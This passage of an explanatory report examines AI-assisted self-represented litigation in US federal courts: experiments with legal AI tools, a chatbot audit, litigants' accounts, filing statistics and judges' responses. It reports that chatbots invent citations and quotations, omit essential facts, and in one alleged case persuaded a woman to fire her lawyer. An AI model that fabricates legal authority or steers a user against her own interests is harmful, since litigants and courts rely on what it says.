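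Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about 26% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when judging whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, though the mistakes misled some of them.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are both obsolete, so current models would probably do better on the same tasks. The difference in users is a larger obstacle to applying these results to a pro se plaintiff. The students in the default-judgment trial had legal education, training for the specific task and a quotation they could check for every recommendation. The warehouse worker probably has none of these. She may gain more from AI than a law student does because her own draft would be worse, or she may gain less because she can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. *From Process to Evidence*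 (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, says there appears to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

In the trial's sample of 92 default requests, the Los Angeles court had rejected none for the defects the researchers looked for, although six had flaws serious enough to prevent a judgment. An AI tool that detects such flaws could protect defendants who never come to court, without their having to use AI themselves.

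Legal aid lawyers also like the technology. Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap* reports that in a month-long pilot with 91 participants, 90% said AI had made them more productive. Only a quarter called the gain medium or high, and these are the participants' own impressions. If legal aid offices can handle more clients this way, some people who now sue alone might get a lawyer instead.

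### Tests of AI-written complaints

A few experiments have tested complaints directly. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), several AI models and a human expert each drafted a consumer complaint for someone who got food poisoning after finding an insect in a restaurant drink. Reviewers gave the expert's complaint an average rating of about 3.9, slightly below the rating for Claude 3, an Anthropic model now several generations old. The other models did worse. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with securities lawsuits over cryptocurrency, in which complaints written by GPT models were nearly as convincing as those written by lawyers, though shorter and less detailed.

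Even old models could write a respectable complaint when someone gave them a clear set of facts. That probably holds in federal court too, and it fits the Miami finding that AI-flagged complaints cite more law. But the researchers chose the facts, and that is the step where a plaintiff without a lawyer is most likely to go wrong. A good rating also doesn't show that a complaint would survive a motion to dismiss.

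The choice of grader also affects the results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o and a human examining committee both graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. They largely agreed about style, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument, and missed many weaknesses that the committee had found. GPT-4o is also out of date, but the result is a reason to distrust any test of legal writing graded only by an AI model.

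### Whether people trust chatbot advice

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) studied how readers respond to legal advice. In its first experiment, people without legal training read advice on traffic, planning and property law from either GPT-4o or lawyers in the United Kingdom. They rated their willingness to act on each piece of advice on a scale of 1 to 9, and only some of them knew which advice came from AI. Overall, the paper found that lay people can tell the two sources apart but still favor the AI's advice.

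This gives some support to Cohen-Sasson's suggestion that chatbots encourage people to sue, since people act only on advice that persuades them. But the ratings don't show whether the advice was right, and saying that one would act on it is much easier than filing a lawsuit.

### An audit of 23 chatbots

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on the advice itself in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They collected 65 court decisions about people without a law license who had given others legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each client's situation in the first person and followed it with three requests for the kind of help the court had said only a lawyer may give. They sent these prompts to 23 models released since 2023, three times with the person's location and three times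 without, and collected 26,910 replies.

The chatbots gave legal advice in 58.4% of the replies, meaning that they applied the law to the person's own situation instead of explaining it in general. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model when the audit began in July 2026, though a newer version has since replaced it. It gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice between the two releases, but the models also differ in other ways.

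The 58.4% figure measures how willing the chatbots were to give advice, not how often the advice was wrong. Because the researchers wrote the requests to draw out advice, the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give it in ordinary legal conversations. An AI model sorted the replies. On a test set, its agreement with two human reviewers was only moderate to good, at 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.78. The sorting is accurate enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the two Claude models, but not small differences.

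Chatbots recommended a lawyer or legal aid group in 81% of replies. Nearly all the models did this less often after the first request. Escher and colleagues report that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the trend is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077).

Four practicing lawyers each read ten of the conversations to judge their quality. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their main complaint, ahead of invented citations, was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some of the suggested steps could have brought a person to the attention of officials seeking to deport them.

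This criticism probably applies to federal complaints too, and it fits Cohen-Sasson's suggestion that AI can polish a complaint without adding the facts it needs. But four lawyers and 40 conversations are a small sample, and the lawyers did not compare the chatbots' advice with what people would have worked out alone. The audit therefore can't show whether someone who can't afford a lawyer is better off without a chatbot.

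Specialized legal tools also make mistakes. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025), including Dan Ho of the Stanford study, tested AI research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The products gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, and the rates don't describe current products or the general chatbots that most people without lawyers use. The rates include answers that cited a real decision for something it doesn't support, as well as answers that invented cases.

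### Trials under way in Los Angeles

The closest thing to a trial of AI help with real litigants is a randomized trial of non-AI measures in the Los Angeles eviction court, where more than half of tenants filed no answer to the landlord's claim in 2023. Researchers there are testing clearer notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court papers, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

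The same team is piloting three AI tools. One is a version of the default-judgment checker for court staff, another directs people to legal help based on their answers about their situation, and a third is a platform for settling disputes online. The team plans to evaluate all three in real cases, with a type of grant that lasts up to three years. The results could show whether AI helps tenants respond in time or avoid a wrongful judgment. None of the tools drafts a complaint for someone who wants to sue.

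## What litigants and their opponents report

The most detailed accounts of people using AI in their own lawsuits come from the litigants and the lawyers who oppose them. These accounts can show how people use AI but not how often it works, because reporters pick unusual cases and failures are better documented than successes. There is no database of people who won with AI's help, as Strom (2026) points out in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, though there is a well-known one of people caught relying on material that AI made up.

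### The Zhongs' suits against four universities

Stanley Zhong and his father, Nan, filed AI-drafted complaints accusing four universities of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Sixteen of the 18 colleges Stanley applied to had rejected him despite his near-perfect SAT score, and Google then hired him as an engineer. The complaint against the University of California ran to 291 pages, according to the Miami Herald's *Rejected by 16 colleges, 18-year-old got job at Google*.

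About 80 lawyers and organizations turned the Zhongs down. Some didn't want to take on institutions with far more money, and others feared threats. According to KUOW's *AI as an attorney?*, some also doubted that the courts would side with the Zhongs.

Nan Zhong asks ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to build arguments, draft documents and check each other's work. He told KUOW that they still sometimes make up quotations, so he reviews every document himself. He also uses them to look for mistakes in the universities' filings, and says they found nearly a dozen legal errors in one. He told Law360 Pulse that AI helped him push back when opposing lawyers threatened to seek their fees from him.

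In August 2026, a federal judge in Seattle partly rejected the University of Washington's motion to dismiss (Fox News, *Star student rejected by 16 colleges, hired by Google, gets legal win*, 2026). Stanley can pursue his claims under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. The judge dismissed several other claims and, according to the university, two of the three plaintiffs. The progress of the suits against the University of California, the University of Michigan and Cornell is unclear.

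Nan Zhong told Fox News that the judge had found enough factual allegations to support their case. But a judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that the university discriminated. The ruling was also based partly on sovereign immunity, a doctrine that protects state institutions from many lawsuits. The university says it gives priority to Washington residents and that its computer science school rejected 98% of out-of-state applicants the year Stanley applied.

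The ruling also doesn't support Nan Zhong's claim that AI is at least as good as the country's top lawyers. Still, the Zhongs got at least one claim past a motion to dismiss, which most people without a lawyer fail to do. It is hard to say how much AI contributed to that, since the Zhongs both work in software and have put a lot of effort into checking its output.

### SEC v. Brown

Matthew Brown built a more elaborate system for the defense after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued Brown and Brown's company. Brown worked largely without a lawyer, using several commercial language models, searchable collections of case documents and specialized AI agents. These helped with research, drafting, discovery and preparation for depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial. Brown also used them to test the arguments for weaknesses.

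Brown lost on liability when the court granted the SEC partial summary judgment. As of September 26, 2026, the court had not decided on remedies.

This account is Brown's own, and Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Brown's article about the case. Brown separates the docket record from personal recollection, describes failures, and accepts that the case doesn't show AI can replace a lawyer. But Brown designed the system, judged how well it worked and had a personal stake in the lawsuit. The loss doesn't show that AI hurt the defense either, because a lawyer might have lost too.

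Brown's most useful finding is that the software was cheap, but using it took considerable time and technical skill and carried a considerable risk of error. The finding is more credible because it makes the system look less impressive. It also suggests that the effort of suing without a lawyer, c in Shah and Levy's model, may fall by less than the price of a chatbot subscription implies.

The Zhongs, Brown and the Vermont guide's author all had some way of checking AI's work. The guide's author paid a freelance lawyer to review a draft. People who don't check are less likely to write about their methods and more likely to appear in their opponents' accounts.

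### What employers and lenders describe

Defense lawyers complain most about the speed and volume of filings. In Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), a lawyer at the firm, which represents employers, recalls filing an answer to a complaint and receiving a seven-page attack on it within 30 minutes. Vu (2025), a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, describes plaintiffs who file briefs against routine requests for more time, which lawyers rarely contest. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* cites a suit against a Delaware college in which the plaintiff made more than 49 filings, and another case with a 112-page brief full of fictitious decisions. Tyminski's opponent similarly filed five or six amended complaints.

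Before AI, a defense lawyer could often deal quickly with a confused filing. Colbert says the new ones look professional enough to need a full response but contain so many legal mistakes that they take a long time to untangle.

Mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments and handle foreclosures, report similar problems. According to Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, they have seen a significant rise in pro se suits since 2024, typically from borrowers facing foreclosure. These borrowers may benefit from delay even if their suits fail. Briggett warns in *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders* that AI-assisted filings can prolong a lender's efforts to enforce a loan.

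Jonathan Kolodziej, a lawyer who defends mortgage servicers, says invented cases have become less common but AI still misreads real ones (Bradley, *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits*, 2026). This change may not save opposing lawyers much work, because they can find out in a minute or two that a case doesn't exist but have to read a real one to see whether it supports the argument.

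In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) accept that AI can improve access to justice, but say it also helps opportunistic claimants send businesses polished settlement demands. Court data can't show how many of these demands are sent, because some never reach a court.

Defense lawyers disagree on whether AI makes claims more likely to succeed. Evan Shenkman of Fisher Phillips thinks a better-written complaint is more likely to survive a motion to dismiss. Kolodziej sees little change in outcomes, which is closer to what Shah and Levy found.

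Strom reports that in March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If the insurer can prove this, the case would be a clear example of AI causing litigation that otherwise would not have happened.

### Where the 49% and 69% figures come from

Defense firms are the source of two figures in Strom's article, a 49% rise in pro se employment suits and a 69% rise in pro se housing suits. The table shows the counts behind them and two related ones.

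| Pro se suits | Earlier count | Later count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, nationwide | 4,100 in 2024 | 6,400 in 2025 | Fisher Phillips |
| Employment, federal courts | 2,052 in 2021 | 4,388 in 2025 | Lex Machina, cited by Baker Donelson |
| Fair Housing Act, federal courts | 421 in 2024 | 531 in January–September 2025 | Vu, using Lex Machina |
| Disability access, federal courts | 1,774 in 2024 | 1,867 in January–September 2025 | Vu, using Lex Machina |

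The 49% figure doesn't match Fisher Phillips' own counts, which rose 56%, from 4,100 to 6,400. Rounding to the nearest hundred can't explain the difference. The firm says only that it compiled the data itself. Its total is probably higher than Lex Machina's because it includes state courts.

The Lex Machina count is better defined, but it starts in 2021, when pro se filings were unusually low because of the pandemic. Employment suits filed by lawyers also grew by about 16% over those four years in the same data. In a webcast summarized by LexisNexis, which owns Lex Machina, employment specialists attributed the growth in some types of claim to long Covid, disputes over remote work and recent Supreme Court decisions that help workers. Those causes could have increased pro se suits too, though probably not enough to more than double them.

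Vu's 69% is the rise in the monthly average of housing suits, from about 35 in 2024 to 59 in 2025. The monthly average of disability access suits, which accuse businesses open to the public of failing to accommodate disabled people, rose 40%. If both kinds of suit continued at that pace, they would add about 1,000 cases in 2025, about a tenth of the national rise in pro se cases between fiscal 2024 and 2025.

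None of these counts shows which plaintiffs used AI. Vu infers AI use from signs such as citations to nonexistent cases, briefs that arrive faster than anyone could type them, and writing much better than the plaintiff's spoken English. The last sign is weak, because a friend or relative may have helped with the writing.

### How much more the defense costs

The usual estimate that AI-assisted pro se cases add 10% to 15% to defense costs comes from lawyers at one firm, Fisher Phillips, and is not a measurement. Kristin White told Strom that defending one of these cases can cost 10% to 15% more than defending a typical employment claim. In the firm's own article, her colleague Steve Cupp advises businesses to increase their spending by that much to deal with the surge. White's figure is a cost per case, while Cupp's also depends on how many cases a business faces.

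Vu told Strom that disability cases against AI-assisted plaintiffs cost far more than usual, but Vu's five-partner team had handled as few as four such cases since mid-2025.

One court ruling gives a dollar amount for the defendants' costs. A man had sued Verisign and ICANN, which help run the internet's address system, over names such as "a.com". The defendants' lawyers at Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for the time they spent looking up fake citations and answering bad-faith filings. The judge awarded just over $66,000. The man has appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed. The case is extreme, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary one costs.

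Defense firms also have a financial interest in the problem. Fisher Phillips tells employers to expect more motions, have lawyers verify citations and be prepared to go to trial, all work that it sells. The same few lawyers appear in several of these accounts, so there are fewer independent witnesses than the number of articles suggests. White and Vu are both in Strom's article, for instance, and Vu also speaks in Seyfarth's *National Mortgage News Quotes Minh Vu on AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026).

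Their basic complaint is still believable. Shah and Levy's docket counts also show that the average pro se case got busier, though so did cases with lawyers on both sides. But higher costs for defendants don't show that the claims are bad. In one of Fisher Phillips' examples, a plaintiff who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages got an unusually large settlement for someone without a lawyer. The employer may have paid to avoid more work, or the plaintiff may have had a good claim and finally been able to present it properly.

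### The database of invented citations

Damien Charlotin's database had 2,184 cases worldwide on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the list and counted 885 US cases involving pro se litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The pro se share, 59%, had hardly changed since the start of June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60% of 1,058 cases.

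Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material AI made up, and warns that the database doesn't track all fake citations. For a fake citation to be included, someone has to notice it, a judge has to discuss it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor has to find that decision. If people filed 1,000 documents with fake citations every year, and 5% of them led to an entry one year and 15% the next, entries would rise from 50 to 150 even though fake citations were no more common.

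An error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. The number of entries can keep growing even if Kolodziej is right that fabrications are becoming less common, because more people may be using AI. Many entries also record only a warning or an order to explain, rather than a punishment.

For the same reasons, the 59% doesn't show that people without lawyers make more of these errors than lawyers do. People without lawyers often face a lawyer who now checks every citation, and Cupp has appeared before at least one judge who expects defense lawyers to report fakes. A lawyer's fake citation may be less likely to be caught when the opponent has no legal training. But a judge may ignore a pro se litigant's fake citation without writing about it.

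Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, analyzed the database in 2025 and focused on the harm to the litigants themselves. In a passage Willison quotes, Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who can't afford a lawyer.

### Reports from other countries

In June 2026, the database had 173 cases from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had 1,116, but Canada had more per person. Because the database relies partly on contributors, differences between countries may reflect who sends in cases.

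A separate Canadian search, described by Law360 Canada, found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 that identified citations to nonexistent cases, only seven of them from 2024. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges also say papers from people without lawyers have become cleaner but longer, and take more work to verify. American defense lawyers describe something similar, although they, unlike judges, bill clients for their work.

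The British total covers all courts and tribunals, so it doesn't show whether employment tribunals, where workers often represent themselves, have had a surge like the one American employers report.

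## How federal judges and courts are responding

After a divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old who lives in Minnesota, sued a state judge, his former wife and her lawyer in federal court. He asked for $275,000 in a handwritten complaint. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction, meaning it had no legal power to hear the dispute. Three months later, Sauve filed a typed complaint prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. He added 50 other papers, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of decisions that supposedly supported him.

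Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the second suit in a 14-page ruling and said the court would shred anything else Sauve sent, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Schiltz wrote that a plaintiff can't "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a claim.

Before that order, the court had to process every paper Sauve filed, since Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids clerks to refuse a paper just because it is in the wrong form. Someone had to read each one, caption it and enter it in the public docket, as TechSpot describes.

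Better writing probably couldn't have saved the suit. Federal district courts can't review a state court's judgment in a divorce, and judges are generally immune from suits for damages over their rulings. In January, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2026) upheld a Minnesota court's dismissal of a similar suit, which another plaintiff without a lawyer had brought against a state judge and several lawyers.

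Schiltz told The New York Times that the trend is "an existential threat to the federal courts." The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in an alert to businesses, *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, that every filing takes time to review, screen and dismiss, which leaves judges less time for other cases.

Minnesota's federal court received 443 non-prisoner pro se cases in fiscal 2025, 129 more than the year before, or about 18 more for each of its seven judgeships. The number of new lawsuits doesn't look existential by itself, but the number of papers filed in each case may matter more. Sauve's 50 additional papers are more than twice the 23 docket entries that an average pro se case now generates in its first six months, and that average includes the other side's papers and the judge's orders.

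### Clearer papers, but more of them

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has also noticed more filings from people without lawyers and attributes this to AI. But she told Kim that the pleadings are better drafted. She gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants wrote themselves, though she has to watch for invented cases and quotations. She can also help people more when she understands their arguments. People who used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently, because they have rehearsed with a chatbot.

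This is one judge's impression. Braswell recognizes AI by its prose and sometimes by its mistakes, so she may not notice when someone has used it lightly or edited its output well.

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has seen chatbots make settlement talks harder. A plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard suspected the number came from ChatGPT. "It's like Dr. Google went to law school," she told Kim. She explained the law to the plaintiff and suggested a lower amount.

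Schiltz and Braswell could both be right, because a judge can spend less time on each document and still have more work. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases generated 2.58 times as many docket entries per court as before AI. To keep the total time the same, judges and staff would have to spend 61% less time on the average entry. Clearer prose is unlikely to save that much time, since many entries are short notices that were always quick to read.

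### Screening cases with fee waivers

Federal law requires courts to screen a case when the plaintiff asks not to pay the filing fee, and this is a court's earliest opportunity to end a weak case. A docket from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) shows how quickly a case can end this way. On March 21, the clerk gave a plaintiff permission to file electronically. Six days later, Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the case and refused the fee waiver. The plaintiff could bring the state-law claims again, but not the federal civil rights claims.

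Magnuson also certified that nobody could appeal the ruling in good faith. The plaintiff still asked for a fee waiver for an appeal, which made more work for the court in a case that had ended within days. The judge refused the request in April.

In *Sinkfield v. Guterres* (2025), Judge Katherine Menendez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed a suit as frivolous, so she didn't need to decide on the fee waiver. She had interpreted the eleventh item on the docket as a request for the waiver.

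Both judges dismissed these cases because of defects in the claims, not because of AI. Courts had the power to do this long before chatbots, and it works the same way no matter how the plaintiff wrote the complaint.

Its main weakness is that it misses most of the new cases because, by Cohen-Sasson's counts, plaintiffs without a fee waiver account for roughly three-quarters of the growth in pro se filings. Judges can also dismiss those cases early, and must if they find they lack jurisdiction.

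ArentFox Schiff warns that baseless cases may now survive the first screening and last longer because they look more professional. Shah and Levy's figures on speed and dismissals don't show this, but they only cover cases filed through mid-2025, and chatbots have improved since then.

### Overlong complaints

Rule 8 requires a complaint to contain a "short and plain statement" of the claim. An order in *Driver v. Super Steel* (2026) describes complaints that were far from short and plain. In the summer of 2025, one man filed three federal lawsuits without a lawyer and replaced each complaint within two weeks. One replacement made 21 claims over 36 pages that weren't double-spaced, and another was 67 pages long.

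Rule 15 lets a plaintiff replace a complaint once without permission early in a case. Any work the judge has done on the original may then be wasted. A chatbot makes it easy to write a new version, though people have also written very long complaints without chatbots.

A judge can dismiss a complaint for being too long, even if the defendant hasn't asked. Schiltz wrote in 2011 that Rule 8 "has the force of law, and it must be followed." In a 2025 case that quotes him, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called a complaint "self-evidently neither short nor plain." The court said it would have let the plaintiff write a new one if length and complexity had been the only defects. But the complaint had many other problems, including that the plaintiff wanted a federal court to interfere with a state criminal prosecution, which federal courts normally refuse to do. The court had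 already explained this when it dismissed the plaintiff's previous lawsuit.

A judge who enforces Rule 8 therefore often has to read a second complaint. It should be shorter than the first, which helps both the judge and the defendant.

### Striking or ignoring papers

Judges can also strike a filing, which means the court disregards it. A court struck most of the very long amended complaints that James Tyminski's opponent filed.

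Some courts warn people in advance. In November, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) told a person challenging their detention that it might refuse to consider any filing that cited nonexistent authorities because of obvious AI use. This seems to have been a standard warning rather than a response to anything the petitioner had done. The petitioner next filed a letter two weeks later, and the judge dismissed the case at the end of December because the petitioner hadn't pursued it.

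A judge who refuses to consider a filing with fake citations doesn't have to answer its arguments, but someone first has to look up the citations to discover they are fake. Page limits usually apply to briefs and motions rather than complaints, and they don't limit how many papers a person can file.

### Fines and other sanctions

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In an October order in a suit against the mortgage company Nest Home Lending, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) treated the use of a fake decision as a violation.

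A judge who wants to punish someone without a request from the other side must first issue an order to show cause, which describes what the person did wrong and gives them a chance to explain. The Colorado order was eight pages long and already the 41st item on the docket. The magistrate judge issued another decision on the plaintiffs' citations on November 28, according to *AI sanction cases archive* (2025). The court had to write both decisions in addition to any work on the lawsuit itself.

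A Michigan case took even longer. In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou noticed citations with errors typical of AI in a filing by Paul Kimmel, a defendant without a lawyer, and told him to check his citations in future. She issued another order about his filings on November 19. On December 1, she imposed $2,900 in sanctions for a pattern of misleading filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

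Other courts have made people who filed false citations pay their opponents' costs. The Colorado order cites a 2025 case in which a federal court in Mississippi did this in a suit against Amazon.

A litigant's use of AI can create considerable work for the other side even if the judge imposes no fine. *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (Mealey's, 2025) covers a Nevada case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer asked a federal judge to reconsider a ruling. The judge refused and found additional instances of likely AI use. One defendant had complained that a few clicks by the plaintiff left everyone else "forced to scour the record for inaccuracies."

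Sanctions are less effective against people without lawyers than against lawyers, who can lose clients or a license. In a case against a lawyer in the same sanctions archive, the court struck the lawyer's briefs, awarded the defendants their legal fees, and had copies of its order sent to the client and the state bar. People who represent themselves have no clients or license to lose, and a fine is a weak threat to someone with no money. The Decoder reports that Sauve was living out of his car and planned to use AI to write papers good enough for the Supreme Court.

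A judge can also dismiss a case as a sanction. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California state judge did this after plaintiffs without a lawyer repeatedly presented, as real testimony, a video of someone reciting an absent witness's words.

Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* argues that people without lawyers are poorly equipped to detect AI's mistakes, and finds that courts vary in how much they tolerate those mistakes. How much blame someone deserves for an error they couldn't recognize is debatable, but it should depend on the mistake. Anyone can use a free website such as CourtListener to check whether a decision exists, so a warning to do so is easy to follow. It is much harder for a person without legal training to tell whether a real decision supports their argument.

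Appeals judges have expressed both concern and optimism about AI. In January 2026, after a litigant without a lawyer apparently cited cases that AI had invented, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, said that accuracy and honesty still matter. Judge Michael Scudder of the same court wrote in a decision this year that AI offers "great promise" for people who can't pay for a lawyer.

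### Orders against future filings

Schiltz's shredding order is an unusually blunt version of an old remedy. A federal court can require someone who keeps filing baseless papers to get permission before filing again. Because people have a constitutional right to go to court, appeals courts generally expect the judge to give the person notice and a chance to object, document the abuse, and restrict filings no more than necessary.

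Neither The Decoder nor TechSpot says whether the order stops Sauve from starting a new lawsuit or only from filing more papers in the closed one. If it covers only the closed case, he could sue again by paying another fee or asking for another waiver.

State courts use the same remedy. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that on November 18 a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing papers in his case without a lawyer. He had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, such a ban is close to complete.

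These orders can stop one person from taking up a great deal of a court's time, but they can't do much about the national increase. A judge can impose one only after the person has filed many papers, while most of the growth seems to come from new filers.

### Bans, warnings and disclosure rules

One judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio forbids both lawyers and people without a lawyer from using any AI to prepare a filing. The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* lists penalties that include fines, contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit. The ban doesn't cover information from legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis or from search engines such as Google and Bing.

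Those exceptions have become hard to apply because the legal databases now sell AI research tools and Google puts AI-written answers above its search results. A ban is also hard to enforce. Unless someone admits to using AI or cites a fake case, the judge would have to rely on the style of the writing or on a detector. If people did obey the ban, the judge would lose the clearer papers that Braswell finds useful.

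The Eastern District of Texas takes a milder approach. Since December 2023, its local rules have allowed people without lawyers to use AI but required them to check everything it produces. The rules also state that Rule 11 still applies. These provisions add little to litigants' existing legal duties, though many people without lawyers have probably never heard of Rule 11.

ArentFox Schiff says a growing number of courts have issued orders warning people without lawyers that AI use could lead to fines or dismissal. The warnings may prevent some fake citations, but they are unlikely to reduce the number of lawsuits. Most people will see a judge's standing order only after they have filed, because they don't know beforehand which judge will get the case.

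Many of the requirements that lawyers certify their use of AI are standing orders like the one in Ohio, which apply only to the cases of the judge who issued them. Shah and Levy therefore probably overstate when they write that most federal districts have such a requirement. Some judges require filers to disclose that they used AI, others require them to state that a person checked the result, and many require neither. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certification rule for lawyers and people without lawyers in 2023 but dropped it the next year.

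### Whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential

During discovery, the warehouse worker's employer could ask for everything she had typed into ChatGPT about her case. She might have given a first account that differs from her complaint, or admitted doubts about whether she was fired because of her race. A plaintiffs' lawyer says in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* that disclosing early views like these could damage a plaintiff's case.

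Two legal doctrines might protect her. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In civil cases, Rule 26 applies the work-product doctrine to what a party prepares as well as what a lawyer prepares.

Federal courts reached different results in three rulings in early 2026:

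| Court | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer in an employment discrimination case, using ChatGPT | Protected as work product |
| New York, the same day | A defendant in a securities fraud case, using Claude | Not protected by either doctrine |
| Colorado, March (Braswell) | A litigant without a lawyer | Protected |

The New York court reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant hadn't used it at his lawyer's direction. It also said that users can't reasonably expect confidentiality, because AI companies can disclose their data to others. Braswell disagreed with that last point. She accepted that the companies collect users' data but wrote that this "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy."

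The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The New York criminal defendant had a lawyer but used the chatbot on his own. The people in Michigan and Colorado represented themselves, so their preparations fit the work-product rule more easily. Telling an outsider usually destroys attorney-client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if the opponent sees it or is likely to. A chatbot company's access to the conversation is therefore a much better argument against privilege than against work-product protection.

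The warehouse worker would have a good argument for keeping her chats private, but she might not win. One trial court's ruling doesn't bind another, and Kim reported in June that the courts were still split. William Garfinkel, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, told Kim there is a good argument for giving such conversations some protection. Even if a court protected her chats, the employer could question her about the underlying facts, and it could sometimes get work product by showing a substantial need for it.

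### Are judges barred from drafting with AI?

Shah and Levy also say that federal judges may not use AI to draft opinions, but national policy doesn't appear to go that far. In interim guidance circulated to the federal courts in July 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts allowed judges and staff to use and experiment with AI. It cautioned them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and told them to check what AI produces. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that October. Individual courts can set their own policies.

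A judge who asks AI for a first draft, then checks and rewrites it, would not clearly violate that guidance. But drafting is hard to separate from deciding, because a judge who starts from a persuasive draft may be less likely to consider ruling the other way.

Some judges ban AI drafting in their own chambers. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had such a policy in 2025, but an intern used ChatGPT anyway and errors ended up in a published decision. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had to replace an order that a law clerk had drafted with the AI search tool Perplexity. The errors were of a kind for which courts punish litigants, and both judges explained them in letters to Grassley, who had demanded answers.

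Judges can also adopt a litigant's mistakes without using AI themselves. Saxena describes how a California appeals court reprimanded a state trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied.

More than 60% of federal judges have used AI in their work at least once, according to Harry Surden, a law professor whom Saxena quotes. That could include judges who tried it once and judges who use it daily, so the figure doesn't show how much time AI saves. Braswell uses AI to vet court documents. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit has asked chatbots what ordinary words mean and discussed the answers in published opinions. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Dan Ho objects that a chatbot is not a "lookup engine for American English," because its training shapes its answers. An earlier review by Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found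 that courts were already using AI for both administrative and judicial tasks.

### National rules and staffing

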